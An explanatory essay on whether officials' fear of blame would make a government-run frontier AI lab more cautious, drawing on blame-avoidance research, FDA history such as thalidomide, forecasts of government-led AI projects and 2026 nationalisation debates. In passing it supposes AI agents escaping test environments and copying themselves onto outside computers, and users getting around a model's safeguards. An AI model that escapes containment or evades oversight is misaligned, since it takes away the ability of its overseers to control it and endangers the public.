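# Blame avoidance and risk aversion in public bureaucracies: would they make a state AI lab safer?

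## Blame avoidance, risk aversion and the idea of a state AI lab

A state AI lab is an organisation under government ownership or direct government control that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work now, and some people want the government to take it over. One argument that this would improve safety is that civil servants fear visible failure, because a scandal can end their careers and success rarely does much for them. Supporters expect them to test for longer and release later than a startup racing its rivals for customers and investors. Critics argue that the same fear would lead officials to hide problems, keep quiet about close calls and fall into box-ticking, which means meeting documented requirements without achieving the safety behind them.

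### Fear of risk and fear of blame

Both sides of the argument tend to call officials "risk-averse", but the word covers several things. Strictly, risk aversion is a preference for a more certain outcome over a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff. Someone who takes a sure $50 over a coin toss that pays $120 or nothing is risk-averse, since the toss is worth $60 on average. Blame avoidance is acting to escape or limit blame for a bad outcome, whether or not this reduces the harm. For example, a manager who learns that a safety test has gone badly might avoid blame by moving the sign-off to another department, which leaves the system as dangerous as before.

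A defensive decision is a narrower concept. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer define it in *C. Y. A.* (2018) as choosing an option to protect oneself despite ranking it second-best for the organisation. Their example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires a consulting firm to take the blame if things go wrong.

A false approval lets something unsafe go ahead, as when a lab releases a model that then helps a criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. A false delay holds back something safe, as when a lab spends a year withholding a harmless model that doctors could have used. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when an AI agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer happens to notice before it does any damage.

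Risk aversion, blame avoidance and defensive decisions often occur together, but they don't always. An engineer who dislikes risk may postpone a launch even if no one would ever blame her for a failure, which is risk aversion alone. An official who deletes a worrying test result is avoiding blame by taking a risk, since discovery would bring far more blame than the result itself. The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts blame avoidance into managing the story, moving the responsibility, and choosing procedures that are easy to defend. Only the last necessarily changes what an organisation does about a danger.

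Defensive decisions can even increase risk. Artinger and colleagues describe investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. A manager has less explaining to do after losing money along with the whole market than after staying out of a rising one. An official at a state AI lab could similarly follow a release schedule, despite doubts about its safety, because every other developer had adopted it.

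Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% reported five or more. The sample was partly self-selected and the answers were self-reported. The researchers think the true number is, if anything, higher.

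The survey gives less support to the idea that politics causes defensive decisions. About a third of the managers said that elected local government directly influenced their work, and they reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. Defensive decisions were less common in teams that treated failure as something to learn from and did not look for a culprit. That measure draws on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that admitting errors and raising problems will not bring punishment. The correlation is moderate (-0.31), and a survey cannot show what causes what. A later experiment partly fills that gap. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation and found that low psychological safety, combined with leaders who did not come across as authentic, caused more defensive decisions. So a government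 that wanted a cautious lab would have to attend to how its teams handle error, which public ownership does not determine.

### Why failure weighs more than success

The standard explanation for officials' fear of blame begins with voters. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to negativity bias, voters' tendency to be more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who gives one group a benefit and takes an equal benefit from another should expect to lose more support than he gains.

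Weaver derived from this a set of strategies that politicians would not choose if their main aim were good policy or credit. They can keep an awkward question off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to somebody else, or switch to a more popular position. They will also give up their own power to decide, even when using it could bring them credit.

The last of these, surrendering discretion, can be good for AI safety. A minister who does not want to be the person who stopped a national project might welcome a rule that stops it automatically when a model crosses a set danger threshold. But the same minister might instead hand the decision to a committee that nobody can hold to account.

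Negativity bias can make officials more cautious, as a simple example shows. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a harm of 9 if it goes badly. Release is worth it if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Now suppose that the official who decides gets credit in proportion to the benefit, but blame at three times that rate for the harm. For her the harm counts as 27, so she will refuse any release with a chance of disaster above about 3.6%. When the chance is between 3.6% and 10%, she holds back models that were worth releasing, nearly all of which would have been safe. She therefore makes more false delays and fewer false approvals than the public would want.

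All of this assumes that she will be blamed for a disaster. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will trace it back to her, the expected blame falls to a tenth and she counts the harm as 2.7. She will then approve a release with a 27% chance of disaster, even though her feelings about blame haven't changed.

Weaver was writing about elected politicians, but most people in a state AI lab would be appointed officials or technical staff. Some evidence suggests that unelected officials face the same bias. Nielsen and Moynihan, whose study is the subject of The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, found that seeing performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible for results, but only when the data showed poor results. An official who knows this has a reason to avoid bad results and an equally good reason to avoid producing data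 that would show them.

In research on flood management, *Social Ecological Dynamics of Catchment Resilience* distinguishes first-order risks, such as the flood itself, from second-order risks, which are the dangers to an organisation's own reputation and legitimacy. In Cornwall, second-order risks influenced decisions and prompted action after the severe storms of 2013 and 2014. Fear for its reputation can therefore move an organisation to act, though not necessarily in the right way.

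### What a state AI lab could look like

Much of the argument is framed around a single government building full of civil servants. This is one of several possibilities, and the forecasters who have looked at it most carefully think it is one of the less likely. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a three-hour online workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system to pass a threshold the organisers named AIR-10.

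An AIR-10 system makes leading AI research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new model architectures. In the test the organisers described, some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. The organisers chose this threshold because a system that speeds up AI research could lead quickly to much more powerful systems, and whoever controls the first system may also control those.

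They also define "government-led" strictly. The government has to decide whether and when development starts and stops, and it has to acquire the finished model. A company's training run would not count if the president received daily reports on it and could halt it but never took possession of the model.

On average, the participants gave a 34% chance of a government-led project, assuming that someone in the United States builds an AIR-10 system by the end of 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also asked the participants to split this probability by the form the project would take.

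| Form | What it means | Average forecast | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% | A mixture, probably mostly company staff |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | Company staff |
| Government lab | One government lab does the whole project | 4% | Civil servants, or the staff of a contractor that runs the lab |
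| Nationalised company | A company starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% | Largely former company staff |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | Company staff |

The last column is inferred from the definitions. Even a "government lab" may not be staffed by civil servants. The US Navy owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory, while the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private partner operates it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count both as government labs. The staffing matters for the argument about caution because, in most of these forms, career officials would oversee and approve the technical work, but the people who first noticed something wrong would be company engineers with their own careers to protect.

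The military could also control a state lab. The participants put the chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would run a government-led project at 46%, against 54% for a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Much of a military project would presumably be secret, and officials have less to fear from failures the public cannot see.

There are reasons to treat the 34% with caution. The group had only eleven people, and a three-hour discussion barely changed their views. The organisers also showed them 35 past American technologies, which suggested a higher figure. Governments had led 78% of the very large projects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI developments. Weighting all the categories equally gave an estimate of 59% from history alone. However, four participants thought that AIR-10 might arrive before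 a slow-moving government had a plan, and four pointed out that government labs were far behind the companies in computing power and talent.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the US government might use the Defense Production Act to take control of frontier AI development without owning it. The Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. A government that used it to claim most of the available computing power could in effect stop frontier training anywhere else, although lawyers dispute how far these powers reach. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project would be a good idea, but does not assume that it would be careful. She recommends emergency pauses that technical staff could trigger, a board with binding authority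 and a protected channel for dissent, and warns that a project without enough caution could do more damage than private development.

One episode in 2026 suggests that the warning is fair. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim condemned reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless the company accepted his terms, reportedly to make it remove guardrails from its models. The reported pressure to remove safeguards came from the government, although Hegseth is a political appointee, not a career civil servant, and threatening a company is different from running a state lab.

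### The argument in 2026

Three of the workshop's participants had thought nationalisation unlikely because the political climate did not support it. The climate has since become much more favourable. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mused that it might be better if the government built AGI (AI that matches people across all cognitive work), according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism reported that he added this did not seem very likely on the current path. By June Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, was warning other executives that people who wanted to nationalise the labs had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026).

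The most sweeping demand came at the end of October, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a handful of untrustworthy owners should not hold it. When readers took this for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. He calls it a question of sovereignty. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, come closer to a safety argument, pointing out that the founders of both companies set out to protect the public from corporate AI but were then captured by market incentives too. That is a reason to distrust private labs, but it leaves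 open whether public officials would have better incentives.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, and that officials would stop this process if they chose the winners. This is in effect a warning about false delay across a whole industry. He would deal with the risks of AI through general regulation and broad taxes. Others have objected too, including Michael Bloomberg. Roytburg (2026) covers his attack on President Trump's plan in *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'*.

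Thierer was responding in part to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares. This kind of soft nationalisation is probably easier to achieve than a government lab, but the argument from official caution applies least to it. A shareholder collects profits and may vote on the board, but the company's own managers would still decide when a model was ready.

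## The case that fear of visible failure would make a state lab safer

Few people argue for this view at length, and it mostly appears as an aside. *Whether governments will control AGI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists patience as an attraction of government control, saying that governments "typically have more patience than corporations", but gives no reason. The post also quotes Dave Kasten, who thinks US national security officials come in at least two types: careful people who have managed deterrence for decades, and people who would run another Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

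Other proposals would create some of the conditions that could make officials cautious, but they don't rely on that caution. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into federal agencies, with civil-service pay and stricter oversight from Congress, because they want the labs to answer to the public. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government a half stake in the large AI companies and have it use the votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western labs, mentions bureaucracy only as something that might slow the United States down. It tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

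Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs can go on sale, have written the most about officials' fear of failure. They think this fear leads to deaths, and their complaint is also the best evidence that it slows officials down.

### What officials stand to gain and lose

The founder of a frontier lab usually owns part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. A successful launch raises the value of the founder's stake. A disastrous launch can wipe out that stake, but the founder can't lose more than that without being prosecuted or personally sued, however many other people the launch hurts.

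An official owns no stake in the lab. She might get an award or a promotion for a good launch, but after a bad one she could face a congressional hearing, a critical audit and the end of her career. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for fifteen years, wrote in *Drug Kingpin*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that approving a harmful product can be "a career killer", while keeping a good one off the market usually attracts little attention.

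A state lab would probably also need more people to agree before it released anything. At a startup the chief executive can often overrule a worried safety team, but in a government lab the technical director, the lawyers, a safety board and the secretary's office might each have a veto. Suppose each of four reviewers would wrongly pass a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they judge independently, all four will pass it less than 1% of the time. But if each would pass a safe model 90% of the time, together they will hold up 34% of safe models. The protection shrinks if the reviewers copy one another, and it disappears if each assumes that somebody else has checked.

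Hastings-Woodhouse would build vetoes like these into a centralised project. A board would approve or refuse the training of each new model, staff would have to make an affirmative case for safety at formal checkpoints, and the people estimating the chance of catastrophe would work separately from the people managing the risk. But she presents these as features the designers would have to add, so her proposal isn't evidence that a state lab would have them by default.

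### When a launch is worth the risk

The risk of failure that an official will accept depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a launch gives the person who decides a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, and let p be the chance of failure. The expected gain is (1 − p) × G and the expected loss is p × L, so launching benefits that person on average only when p is below G/(G+L).

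| Whose stakes | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Launching pays when the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Official | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Society, if failure means catastrophe | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Society, if failure means an ordinary bad product | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The figures are invented, and only the ratio of gain to loss in each row affects the result. The founder would launch a model that was more likely than not to fail. When failure means catastrophe, the official's decision is much closer to what society would want, and this is the main argument for a state lab.

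She is still too lax, because she can lose her career only once, and a moderate scandal might end it as surely as a catastrophe would. If the chance of catastrophe is 4%, her expected payoff is 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100, or +0.8, so she approves the launch. For society the same launch is worth 96 − 400, or −304. Ten such launches would carry a one-in-three chance of at least one catastrophe.

Her threshold would match society's if her loss were 500, but an employer probably could not punish anyone five times as severely as by ending a career. Cutting her gain from 5 to 1 would also make them match. A government that wanted cautious officials could therefore do more by refusing to reward launches than by threatening heavier punishment. Bonuses for meeting a release date would undo much of the benefit of public ownership.

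The calculation assumes that officials would get the blame for a catastrophe and would believe one was possible. A contributor to an early forum thread, *Should we nationalize AI development?*, doubted that they would believe it, arguing that the government cared and knew much less about existential risk from AI than the leading companies did. The calculation also leaves out personal dislike of risk, which would lower an official's threshold further if public employees dislike risk more than founders do.

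The bottom row of the table shows the objection to this argument. If failure means only an ordinary bad product, society should accept up to a 50% chance of it, and an official who stops at 4.8% will refuse many products worth having. In this case the founder's judgement is better than hers. The FDA's supporters tend to point to cases like the catastrophe row, and its critics to cases like the bottom row.

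### Thalidomide and the FDA's reputation

In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. West Germans were already taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The FDA assigned the case to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had reviewed only one application before. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for the newest member of staff.

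At the time, a drug application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days, so an official who avoided deciding would have let thalidomide through. Kelsey noticed that Merrell had relied on anecdotes where it needed clinical data, and she held out while a Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits. Germany took the drug off the market in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application four months later.

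Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American number at about 17. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others got it from American doctors, to whom Merrell had sent millions of tablets as "investigational" samples. The FDA at first believed that a few dozen doctors had the samples, but WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that there were many more. Similarly, a state AI lab could refuse to release a model to the public while thousands of its own staff and contractors went on using it.

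Fear of failure may not be why Kelsey withheld approval. Merrell's complaints were immediate, and nobody yet knew the drug was dangerous, so an official who only wanted to avoid trouble had good reason to give in. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote the standard history of the agency, thinks her rigour and persistence were typical of FDA staff, according to a review on the law site Jotwell. If so, much of the caution came from professional standards, which a state lab wouldn't acquire just by making its engineers public employees.

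Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA draws its power from its reputation. Congress, the public, the drug industry and scientists all judge the agency, and it can give orders to large companies because enough of them believe it is competent and vigilant. Such an agency has a lot to lose from one famous mistake. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter called Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event in building this reputation".

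The agency and its allies also used the story. A bill to strengthen drug regulation was stuck in Congress in 1962 when staff of a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, according to a former FDA official's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk. The article appeared in July. In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal that was, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the highest honour open to an American civil servant. By October Congress had passed a law that let the FDA demand proof that drugs worked.

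An official may also earn credit for stopping a launch that would have gone wrong. If that credit is worth 50 to her in the calculation above, it counts against launching as a loss does, and her threshold falls from 4.8% to 5/155, or 3.2%. But Kelsey got her credit because other countries had sold thalidomide and everyone could see the results. If a state lab were the only organisation able to build a dangerous model and quietly decided against releasing it, there would be no such comparison, and the officials responsible might just look timid.

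The FDA's later history shows that a visible failure can damage an agency's reputation. In 2004 it emerged that the agency had been slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a painkiller it had approved, was causing heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. But fear of such damage hadn't made the agency quick to act against a drug already on sale, so caution before approval doesn't guarantee vigilance afterwards.

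### Deaths from delay

Critics have long argued that the FDA's caution also kills people. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while people who die because they lacked a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". According to a 2018 column in The Daily Signal, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug.

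Much of the evidence for the delay dates from the two decades after the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the law had cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about 60% and delayed the rest by two years or more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. A 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive reports that the United States was the 32nd country to approve the cancer drug adriamycin and the 51st to approve rifampin, which treats tuberculosis.

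The 1962 law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so the fall in new drugs doesn't by itself show how many effective ones were lost. Being the 51st country to approve a good drug is harder to excuse, and in cases like rifampin the critics are surely right that patients suffered.

In an account published by the Cato Institute, Miller describes how fear of blame held up the approval of synthetic insulin. He led the FDA team that reviewed it in 1982, and after four months they were ready to recommend approval. His supervisor refused, saying that if anything went wrong later, people would say the agency had rushed it and "we'll be toast". When the supervisor went on vacation a month later, Miller took the file to the supervisor's boss, who signed it. The review took five months, when the average for a new drug was 30.5 months.

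This is one side's story, told decades later by a committed critic of the agency. It is still a good example of a defensive decision, because by Miller's account the supervisor raised no objection to the data and didn't ask for another trial. Delay makes a product safer only if someone uses the time to test it, and there is no sign that anyone would have done so here.

The delays have also become much shorter. In 1992 the FDA began charging companies to review their applications, and it used the money to hire staff, more than doubling its headcount between 2008 and 2019. According to Asterisk, it has been the world's fastest drug reviewer in recent years. Carpenter thinks AIDS and cancer patients, who demanded earlier access to treatments in the 1980s, changed the agency's behaviour far more by attacking its moral reputation than economists had by complaining about slow approvals. A paper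 he led later alleged that rushing to meet review deadlines had led to more safety problems after drugs went on sale, but the FDA disputed this.

Politicians now blame the agency for slowness as well. At a hearing of the Senate HELP Committee, Senator Bill Cassidy told the FDA's commissioner that bureaucracy had delayed new medicines and restricted patients' access to them. In a July 2026 statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member attacked the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. So Schmidt's remark is out of date, and the FDA's caution, which came from one-sided blame, was not permanent. A state lab could lose its caution in the same way once businesses and patients complained about waiting for its models.

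### Whether delay would cost less in AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that new AI models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply in the Substack newsletter Out of Control, applied the case against the FDA to AI. A drug usually treats a few conditions, but a general-purpose model can help read scans, find software flaws and speed up research, so holding it back could slow progress across the whole economy. Models also go out of date in 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop. A review that would delay a drug only modestly could use up most of a model's useful life.

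Both points are good, but whether they settle the question depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose a model has a useful life of a year, a benefit to society of 100 and a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that three months of testing would halve that chance but lose a quarter of the benefit. If a catastrophe does 10,000 of harm, in the same units, launching now is worth 19.2 to society and testing first is worth 34.7. If it does only 100 of harm, launching now is worth 98.4 and testing first 74.3. The critics are therefore right about most software and about any AI model that can't do much damage.

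The founder in the earlier example would launch now in either case, because losing a quarter of the gain matters more to him than lowering the risk. The official would test first, provided she gets as much credit for a launch in June as for one in March. When the stakes are catastrophic, society would want her choice. But if the lab did nothing with the three months, as might have happened under the insulin supervisor, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 0.8% and the value of the launch would fall from 19.2 to −5.6.

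Drugs and frontier AI also differ in which mistakes people can correct. According to a table in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, approving a harmful drug is a self-correcting error, since patients fall ill and the drug comes off the market, while refusing a good one is not, because nobody sees what it would have done. With the most dangerous AI this could be the other way round. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible. Officials could still release a model they had held back too long, though too late for anyone who had died in the meantime. That harm is real, but it weighs less against an error that nobody could undo.

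American officials have already held back a model that its developer thought was ready. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on security grounds, after reports that users could get around its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model even inside the United States, and Anthropic found them so hard to apply that it shut off access altogether. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access about two weeks later. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the episode perhaps the first real test of who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

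The episode fits the idea that officials accept less risk than founders do, but it is weak evidence because political appointees made the decision and never published their evidence. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the result was worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA has an established process and must give technical reasons tied to specific risks. In August the White House decided to share its framework for vetting models only with a select group of companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Carpenter's FDA was cautious because Congress, scientists and the public could judge its work, but outsiders cannot judge the White House's vetting without seeing the framework.

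The officials who stopped Fable 5 and thalidomide were also judging somebody else's product, so they weren't giving up something they had built. The head of a state lab would be deciding whether to hold back a model that she had asked Congress to pay for. Her position would be closer to Merrell's than to Kelsey's, unless officials outside the lab had the power to block a release.

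## The case that avoiding blame would make a state lab less safe

The argument for a cautious state lab assumes that an official who fears blame for a disaster will try to prevent the disaster. Critics think she has easier ways to protect herself. Christopher Hood catalogued them in *The Blame Game* (2011). He argues that blame avoidance shapes how governments divide up responsibility and how officials do their daily work, as well as the excuses they make after a scandal. According to Massey, who reviewed the book on a London School of Economics blog, Hood thinks blame avoidance often leads governments and officials to handle risk in an inflexible and unintelligent way.

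The official in the earlier example gains 5 from a good launch and loses 100 from a disaster. If her lab's new model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, her expected loss is 4. Three months of testing might halve that chance, and so halve her expected loss. But she could also halve her expected loss in an afternoon by sharing the sign-off with another department, if that left only an even chance that she would be blamed for a disaster. Testing would cut society's expected loss from 400 to 200, while sharing the sign-off would leave it at 400.

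Sharing the sign-off also gives her less reason to test afterwards, because halving the risk would then save her 1 instead of 2.

Officials can avoid blame by managing the story, moving the responsibility, or relying on defensible procedures, which Hood calls presentational, agency and policy strategies. They can start managing the story after a failure, but the other two strategies only work if they are in place beforehand, as Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*. Agency and policy strategies could therefore affect a state lab's work for years before anything went wrong.

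### Managing the story

One presentational strategy is to persuade people that nothing serious happened. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied in detail how British authorities dealt with three risks where demands for openness were growing, including pesticides in drinking water. In 1980 the European Community limited these to 0.1 parts per billion, a stand-in for zero. When researchers found that English water often broke the limit, the government cited scientific advice that most of the breaches posed no danger to health. That may have been true. If a model showed dangerous skills in a test, officials at a state AI lab could likewise argue that the test was unrealistic. They might also be right, but they would have a reason to say so even if they were wrong.

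Officials can also respond to a failure by apologising and hoping that everyone moves on. A Scottish minister apologised two weeks into a scandal over school exams in 2000 and stayed in office. If thieves stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the director of a state lab might likewise apologise and dismiss an engineer before anyone had worked out how the thieves got in.

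A third option is to change the subject. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British transport secretary, emailed colleagues suggesting it was a good day to put out news they wanted to bury. A state lab's press office could publish an accident report on the day of a popular launch.

Officials can avoid blame by saying nothing. When consultants published their report on the Scottish exams, ministers did not respond and left the exam agency to answer for it. This would be easy at a state lab, where officials could refuse to discuss any accident on grounds of national security.

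Hood and colleagues used the Scottish scandal, and a similar one in England two years later, to test whether such tactics reduce blame. In Scotland, a newly merged exam agency with a new computer system left 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates with missing or incomplete results. In England, the heads of the exam boards faced accusations of moving grade boundaries, and regrading gave 1,945 candidates better overall results.

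The researchers collected the stories that six newspapers ran on each scandal over about a hundred days, 431 for Scotland and 231 for England. They graded the stories on a five-point "blame thermometer", from the lowest point, where even a government's usual opponents are quiet, to the highest, where its own supporters are calling for resignations. They sorted the responses of ministers and exam officials into nine types. They then used a statistical model to estimate whether the ministers' main responses changed the next day's coverage, allowing for blame that carried over from the day before.

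They expected officeholders to retreat in stages, first denying that there was a problem, then admitting the problem but denying responsibility, and accepting both only when they had to. The two scandals fit this pattern only loosely. Ministers announced inquiries early, for instance, and the head of the Scottish agency resigned on the third day. But ministers did not fully accept responsibility until 14 days into the Scottish scandal and 18 days into the English one, after they had tried other responses. If an AI agent had escaped and were copying itself onto outside computers, it might become impossible to stop during two weeks of denial.

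In Scotland, nothing ministers did had a measurable effect on the next day's blame. In England, seven of the ministers' twelve main responses did. Blame rose after two responses built on denial and fell after the other five. Four of those five included a remedy, such as a promise of regrading, though three of the four also included denials. The fifth was a counter-attack on the regulator the education secretary had just sacked. Her own resignation made no measurable difference to the next day's coverage.

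This evidence counts against critics of a state lab, since fixing the problem seems to have worked better than denying it. But it covers only two scandals, and the researchers could study only failures that newspapers had already found. The most effective way to manage a story may be to keep it out of the papers, and counting press articles can't show how often that works. English ministers also began with denial even though it made things worse, so officials may use a bad tactic as readily as a good one.

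The larger failure also did not lead to the heavier punishment. Scotland had far more affected students, but the English education secretary resigned, while her Scottish counterpart moved to another department.

### Moving the responsibility

The simplest agency strategy is to delegate. In 1995 the British government gave local councils the job of assessing air quality, including levels of benzene, a cancer-causing chemical in car exhausts, but kept responsibility for major roads. Hood and Rothstein suggest that this may have been an attempt to share or shift the blame, because if a town missed its target, the council and the government could each blame the other. The headquarters of a state AI lab could similarly make each research team responsible for the safety of its own models without giving any team the power to stop a training run.

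Contracting work out distances officials from responsibility for it. When the government privatised water companies in England and Wales in 1989, it no longer had direct responsibility for the supply in the places where pesticides were a serious problem. A state lab could hire an outside firm to test its models for dangerous abilities. The firm might bring skill and independence, but the lab's managers would write the contract and could leave out the tests that worried them most. If a model later caused a disaster, the managers could say that an outside firm had cleared it, and the firm could say that nobody had asked it to run the missing tests.

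In a partnership, several organisations decide together. From 1997 the police in Britain had to keep a register of sex offenders, so people could blame them if someone on it reoffended. Police, probation officers and social services responded by sharing what they knew and managing released offenders jointly. Hood and Rothstein think this improved the information everyone had and also spread the blame. A state lab might approve releases through a joint board with an intelligence agency and a contractor, so that nobody could blame any one of them for a bad release.

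Reorganising can abolish the body responsible for a failure. In 2006 British ministers said they would dismantle the Child Support Agency, which had been failing to collect money from absent parents since 1993, and opponents dismissed the plan as rebranding and delay. After an accident, a government could close a state lab's safety office and open a new one under a different name. Nobody might then be responsible for warnings the old office had not yet dealt with.

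Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether delegation protects politicians from blame. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), James, Jilke and colleagues showed 1,000 people photographs of badly damaged roads in an imaginary English town. They randomly split them into four groups of 250, told three of the groups who managed the repairs, and asked everyone how much the local politicians were to blame.

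| What the group learned | Average blame for politicians, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private firm managed them under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians managed them | 80.6 |

Politicians who ran the service themselves got about four points more blame than those who delegated it to a public unit, and about five more than those whose role was not mentioned. Delegating to a private firm seemed to protect politicians less than delegating to the public unit, but the difference was not statistically significant. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that hiring a private firm did reduce blame. The effects were usually weaker in Hong Kong and South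 Korea than in the original Western setting. In another experiment, Piatak and co-authors found that people blamed whoever provided the service directly.

Delegation therefore probably protects politicians a little. If it cut blame for a catastrophe by the same proportion as in the first experiment, about 5%, the official in the example would accept a risk of up to 5.0% instead of 4.8%, only a small increase. But participants were judging politicians over potholes and had nothing at stake themselves. An inquiry into an AI disaster would examine signatures and job descriptions, which might matter much more to an official than public opinion.

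The exam scandals are another reason to doubt that delegation reliably protects ministers from blame. England had more layers between the minister and the exams than Scotland did. The English minister used one of them when she sacked the head of the exam regulator, who responded with damaging allegations about ministers' own involvement, and she was out of office within a month. But whether delegation protects ministers may not matter much for safety. Once one organisation has the authority to stop a launch and another knows the dangers, the lab is less safe, even if the minister who arranged it that way loses her job.

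### How blame differs between countries

The official who takes a risk may not be the person who bears the consequences if it fails, and who bears them depends on the country. Hinterleitner (2020), in *How Political Systems Manage Their Policy Controversies*, compares fifteen "blame games", or public fights over who is responsible, in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. He argues that political institutions largely determine how well officeholders are protected. In some systems they are safe enough to refuse any concession, while in others their opponents can damage them or force a change of policy. Hinterleitner found German blame games much more heated than British ones, although British politics is known for being adversarial and German politics for consensus.

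He also found that some fights that attract enormous attention change nothing, while some that most people never notice force a government to adjust its policy. *Mapping the Influence of Institutional Factors*, a later chapter of the same book, distinguishes cases that put politicians under heavy pressure from cases in which the criticism fell mainly on administrators.

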